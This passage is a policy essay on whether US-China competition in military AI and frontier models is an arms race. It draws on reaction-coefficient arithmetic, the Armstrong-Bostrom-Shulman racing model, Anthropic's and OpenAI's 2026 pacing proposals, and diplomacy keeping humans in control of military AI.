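When the coefficients are 0.2, B's restraint lowers A's arms by a third. At 0.05 it lowers them by a ninth, and at zero it has no effect. If states react only weakly to each other, then, a state has little reason to hope that its rival will return its restraint.

A weaker reaction also removes an objection to speed, which is that the rival will match much of the increase. With a reaction coefficient of 0.2, B has to add 33.3 units to get 16.7 ahead, because A matches half of the increase. With a coefficient of 0.05, A matches only about an eighth, so B adds 25.4 units and gets 22.2 ahead.

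Anyone who thinks that reactions are weak can't argue that American speed is futile because China will match it, or that China would slow down if the United States did. They also can't describe China's pace as a response to America's. The case for racing then has to rest on what China might do with its AI and how much a lead would help the United States prevent it.

Very strong reactions also weaken the case for restraint. At a reaction coefficient of 0.5, both countries keep arming without limit even after B's constant falls to zero. For their arms levels to settle, B would also have to cut its own reaction coefficient below 0.32.

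A also responds slowly. At 0.2, one year after B's constant falls to zero, B has 8.3 fewer units and A has only 0.8 fewer. After five years A has still made less than half of its eventual reduction. An official who judged the policy after a year would wrongly conclude that A had not reciprocated B's restraint. If B raced instead, A would have added only 0.8 units after a year, and the official would wrongly conclude that B's extra speed had provoked almost nothing.

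The evidence on military AI is too imprecise to distinguish a reaction coefficient of 0.05 from one of 0.2. Chinese military writing suggests that the coefficient is above zero, at least for some weapons. But Chinese experts also tend to overestimate American military AI, which could keep them from noticing American restraint and responding to it.

### How long a lead lasts

The industrial revolution gave some countries an advantage that lasted for generations. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre notes that output per person more than doubled between 1830 and 1890 in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

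This is good evidence that a lead in a general-purpose technology can matter enormously. But Europe's advantage came from industry as a whole, and Scharre expects the most important long-term gains from AI to come from civilian uses too. The example is therefore a much stronger argument for spreading AI through the economy than for fielding an AI weapon a year before a rival.

A lead in a single weapon sometimes gives a country a military advantage, but not always. Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Scharre writes that gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage. Prussia's breech-loading rifle, however, helped it win two wars before most other states had such a rifle. A short lead can have lasting results if a country fights before others catch up.

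Arguments about the most advanced AI models assume much more. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the reasoning behind such claims, which is that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence will use it to gain a strategic advantage over everyone else. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and warns that the chance to "lock in" the American lead may not last.

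To secure the lead in its scenarios, Anthropic wants the United States to tighten controls on advanced chips, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and help democracies adopt AI sooner, rather than rely mainly on American companies working faster. The first two policies slow China down, and would also help Anthropic commercially because it competes with Chinese companies.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival can usually catch up within a year, a lead lasts only if something happens during that year to make it grow.

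The usual reason given for expecting a lead in AI to last is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Suppose one company is six months ahead when its models become good enough to make its research four times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has done two years of work at the old pace. The claim that a lead will last therefore depends heavily on how much AI can speed up AI research, which we can't learn from evidence about armies and their budgets.

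American advances can also speed up Chinese AI development even if China doesn't see them as a threat. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many companies use the technique. If Chinese developers do distill American models, each American advance gives them a better model to learn from.

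### Danger without an arms race

Competition over military AI could be dangerous even if Scharre is right that it isn't an arms race. The competition in speed that he describes could make war too fast for people to control. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity" at which combat outpaces human decisions. Political leaders might then be unable to limit or end a war, because their forces would be acting faster than the leaders could give orders.

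Scharre compares this to financial markets, where trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves.

A country's reaction coefficient could be close to zero for spending but high for automation, because letting software fire without waiting for approval may cost almost nothing. Weak reactions in budgets are therefore little evidence against a race to automate.

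Scharre also worries about hurried testing. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. Testers had planned 103 tests of an aerodynamic problem that can make a rotor lose lift, but under schedule pressure they carried out only 33. The same problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

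The V-22 is a convincing example of hurried testing but not of racing, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. Armed forces can evidently cut corners for domestic reasons, and would still do so if everyone stopped talking about a race, but rivalry gives them another reason. The Department of War's January 2026 instruction to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" is the kind of trade-off that worried Scharre.

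Slow bureaucracy doesn't protect against this, since an army can spend years on contracts and then rush the tests. Armed forces also accept accidents that most civilian organisations would not. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all who died. With a new technology, commanders don't know how large a risk they are accepting.

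Scharre wants the United States to spend more on testing, keep people in control of combat operations, and show other countries that it is doing so, but he does not conclude that it should stop competing. Much of his advice holds even if China would not show the same restraint. Better testing prevents American accidents and makes American weapons more reliable whatever the People's Liberation Army does. Keeping people in control is harder to do alone, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

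### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down.

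The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things change:

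- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the risk of disaster rises by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

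| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely. So does a higher µ, because differences in capability then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners. In these examples, more teams make a disaster more likely, but the effect can reverse when µ is high and teams know only their own capability.

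The model's most surprising result is that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. But the model leaves out mistaken beliefs, such as the belief in a missile gap, which accurate information corrected.

When all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. A lead can therefore allow a team to be more cautious, which is an argument for having one. But this benefit depends on the leader using its lead for safety, which most race arguments do not recommend.

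Race arguments may also raise e by persuading a government that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. A government that believes this will accept a higher risk of accidents to prevent that victory. This may be reasonable if the belief is true, but the model shows how much unnecessary risk the government takes if the belief is exaggerated.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single finish line, that only the winner's safety level matters, and that taking fewer precautions always makes a team faster. Teams are also assumed to know exactly how much risk they are taking and to choose their safety level once, so they can't learn from a small accident, and no government can inspect them. These assumptions might roughly describe a race to build AI that surpasses humans, but they fit military AI adoption badly. Armies introduce many systems over many years, and an unreliable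 weapon may harm the army that uses it long before any race is over.

The model may still describe one part of military competition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the dangerous outcome gradually, each lowering its safety standards a little in response to the others. That would be an action-reaction process, but researchers who looked only at budgets or numbers of weapons would miss it.

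### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of the phrase "AI arms race" worry that it may create the race it describes. The anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) challenges the picture of AI as a contest between the United States and China that only one can win. Its contributors, including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, examine where the metaphor came from and how it has influenced policy. Scharre warns more specifically that claims of an arms race may encourage other states to take shortcuts on testing and human control.

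Whether words can have this effect depends on what governments already want. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to accelerate AI development, accelerating is always the better choice when the shared cost is 10, so both would race even if nobody had ever called it a race.

When the shared cost is 20, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival stays at baseline, the country can expect 60 from staying at baseline too and 56 from accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country can expect 24 from staying at baseline and 40 from accelerating. It therefore does better by accelerating once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will. If race talk raised each government's estimate of that chance from 10 to 30 percent, both would accelerate, although both would have preferred that neither did.

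Defenders of the phrase can reply that large organisations need a reason to act. If China really is a threat, an accurate but dull phrase such as "parallel modernisation" might not persuade Congress. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, called for more investment in AI by saying there might be an arms race but the United States was "not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, who ran the US Air Force's weapons purchases, warned of a "digital arms race with China". Feith (2026) told the Senate that "America must win the AI race with China" and that export controls were important to America's advantage.

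The Pentagon's Replicator programme fell far short of its target despite a named rival and a tight deadline, so invoking an arms race is probably more effective at securing funding than at changing how an army works.

Calling military AI adoption an "arms race" may have little effect abroad. If China hardly reacts to American weapons, it is unlikely to react much to American speeches, and someone who dismisses the action-reaction model can't consistently claim that the phrase is driving China to arm. The harm could still be serious at home, where it may lead American officials to accept weapons that nobody has tested properly.

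Any of these effects would be hard to measure. Officials talk about a race most when they are already worried about a rival, so that worry may cause both the talk and any rise in spending that follows.

### The contest to build the most capable models

Much of the debate about an AI race concerns companies trying to build the most capable models, which is a different contest from military adoption. A company's lead lasts months, while an army may take years to use what the company has already built. If American companies stopped improving their models, the Pentagon could still spend a decade bringing the existing ones into its units. A government could also keep AI out of its weapons while its companies kept improving their models.

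Evidence that armies react weakly to each other therefore doesn't show that AI companies also react weakly to each other. The companies watch each other closely, and the nearest competitor is often in the same country. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for slowing down on the dangers of the models themselves, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits within democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

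On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research to make later models more capable.

Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China. But he would give up part of the American lead for safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as answering worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Similarly,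 the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures are uncertain because they come from a model of how AI progress might accelerate, but they suggest that the steps shorten the United States' lead over China only slightly. The steps also give China very little restraint to reciprocate.

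Anthropic may lose more ground to American competitors, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI shares this concern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards are adequate before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

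Their proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman also acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing interest in developing the most capable systems. An agreement among American companies could remove the pressure they put on each other, but it would not address the race argument about China.

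Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what the American lead makes possible. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

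Lifland's plan would test whether China would reciprocate restraint. People who make race arguments usually assume it would not. If the talks took three months and China kept going, a lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink by a quarter to a half. The result might also be ambiguous, because China could slow down for its own reasons or need more than three months to respond.

Beijing's statements so far are discouraging but not decisive. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI. The foreign ministry answered Amodei's first essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a state newspaper called it a Cold War playbook. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned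 that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

These statements all responded to a proposal that combined slowing down with continued limits on China's access to chips, not to an actual American slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Beijing might reject that combination and still accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

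The two governments could prepare for such an agreement before deciding whether they want it. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and develop ways to verify compliance. Without verification, even a government that wanted to match the other's restraint would struggle to know when to do so.

### What governments have agreed on military AI

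Diplomacy on military AI has mostly concerned how armies use the technology, not how fast they adopt it. In 2026, the third summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain took place in A Coruña, Spain. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that 35 countries endorsed its final document, down from about 60 at each of the previous two summits. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

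This is weak evidence that a rival would not reciprocate restraint. The summit documents are not enforceable and typically contain commitments such as following international humanitarian law when using AI. A country could endorse one without slowing down, so we can infer little from a refusal about how that country would respond to a slowdown. Horowitz and Kahn attribute much of the drop in support to the Trump administration's disruption of relations with its allies, which has little to do with Chinese weapons.

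They think that middle powers such as Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea should continue without waiting for the United States and China. The middle powers could share methods for testing AI and using it safely, which would benefit their own forces even if the two largest powers never joined. But they could not stop the United States and China from automating decisions to keep up with each other.

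In November the United States and China reached an understanding on that problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

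Such an agreement would not require either country to buy less or adopt AI more slowly, so it could survive even if their spending kept growing. It would address Scharre's fear of uncontrollable speed more directly than budget cuts would. But it would be difficult to verify, because a software update may allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack without it.
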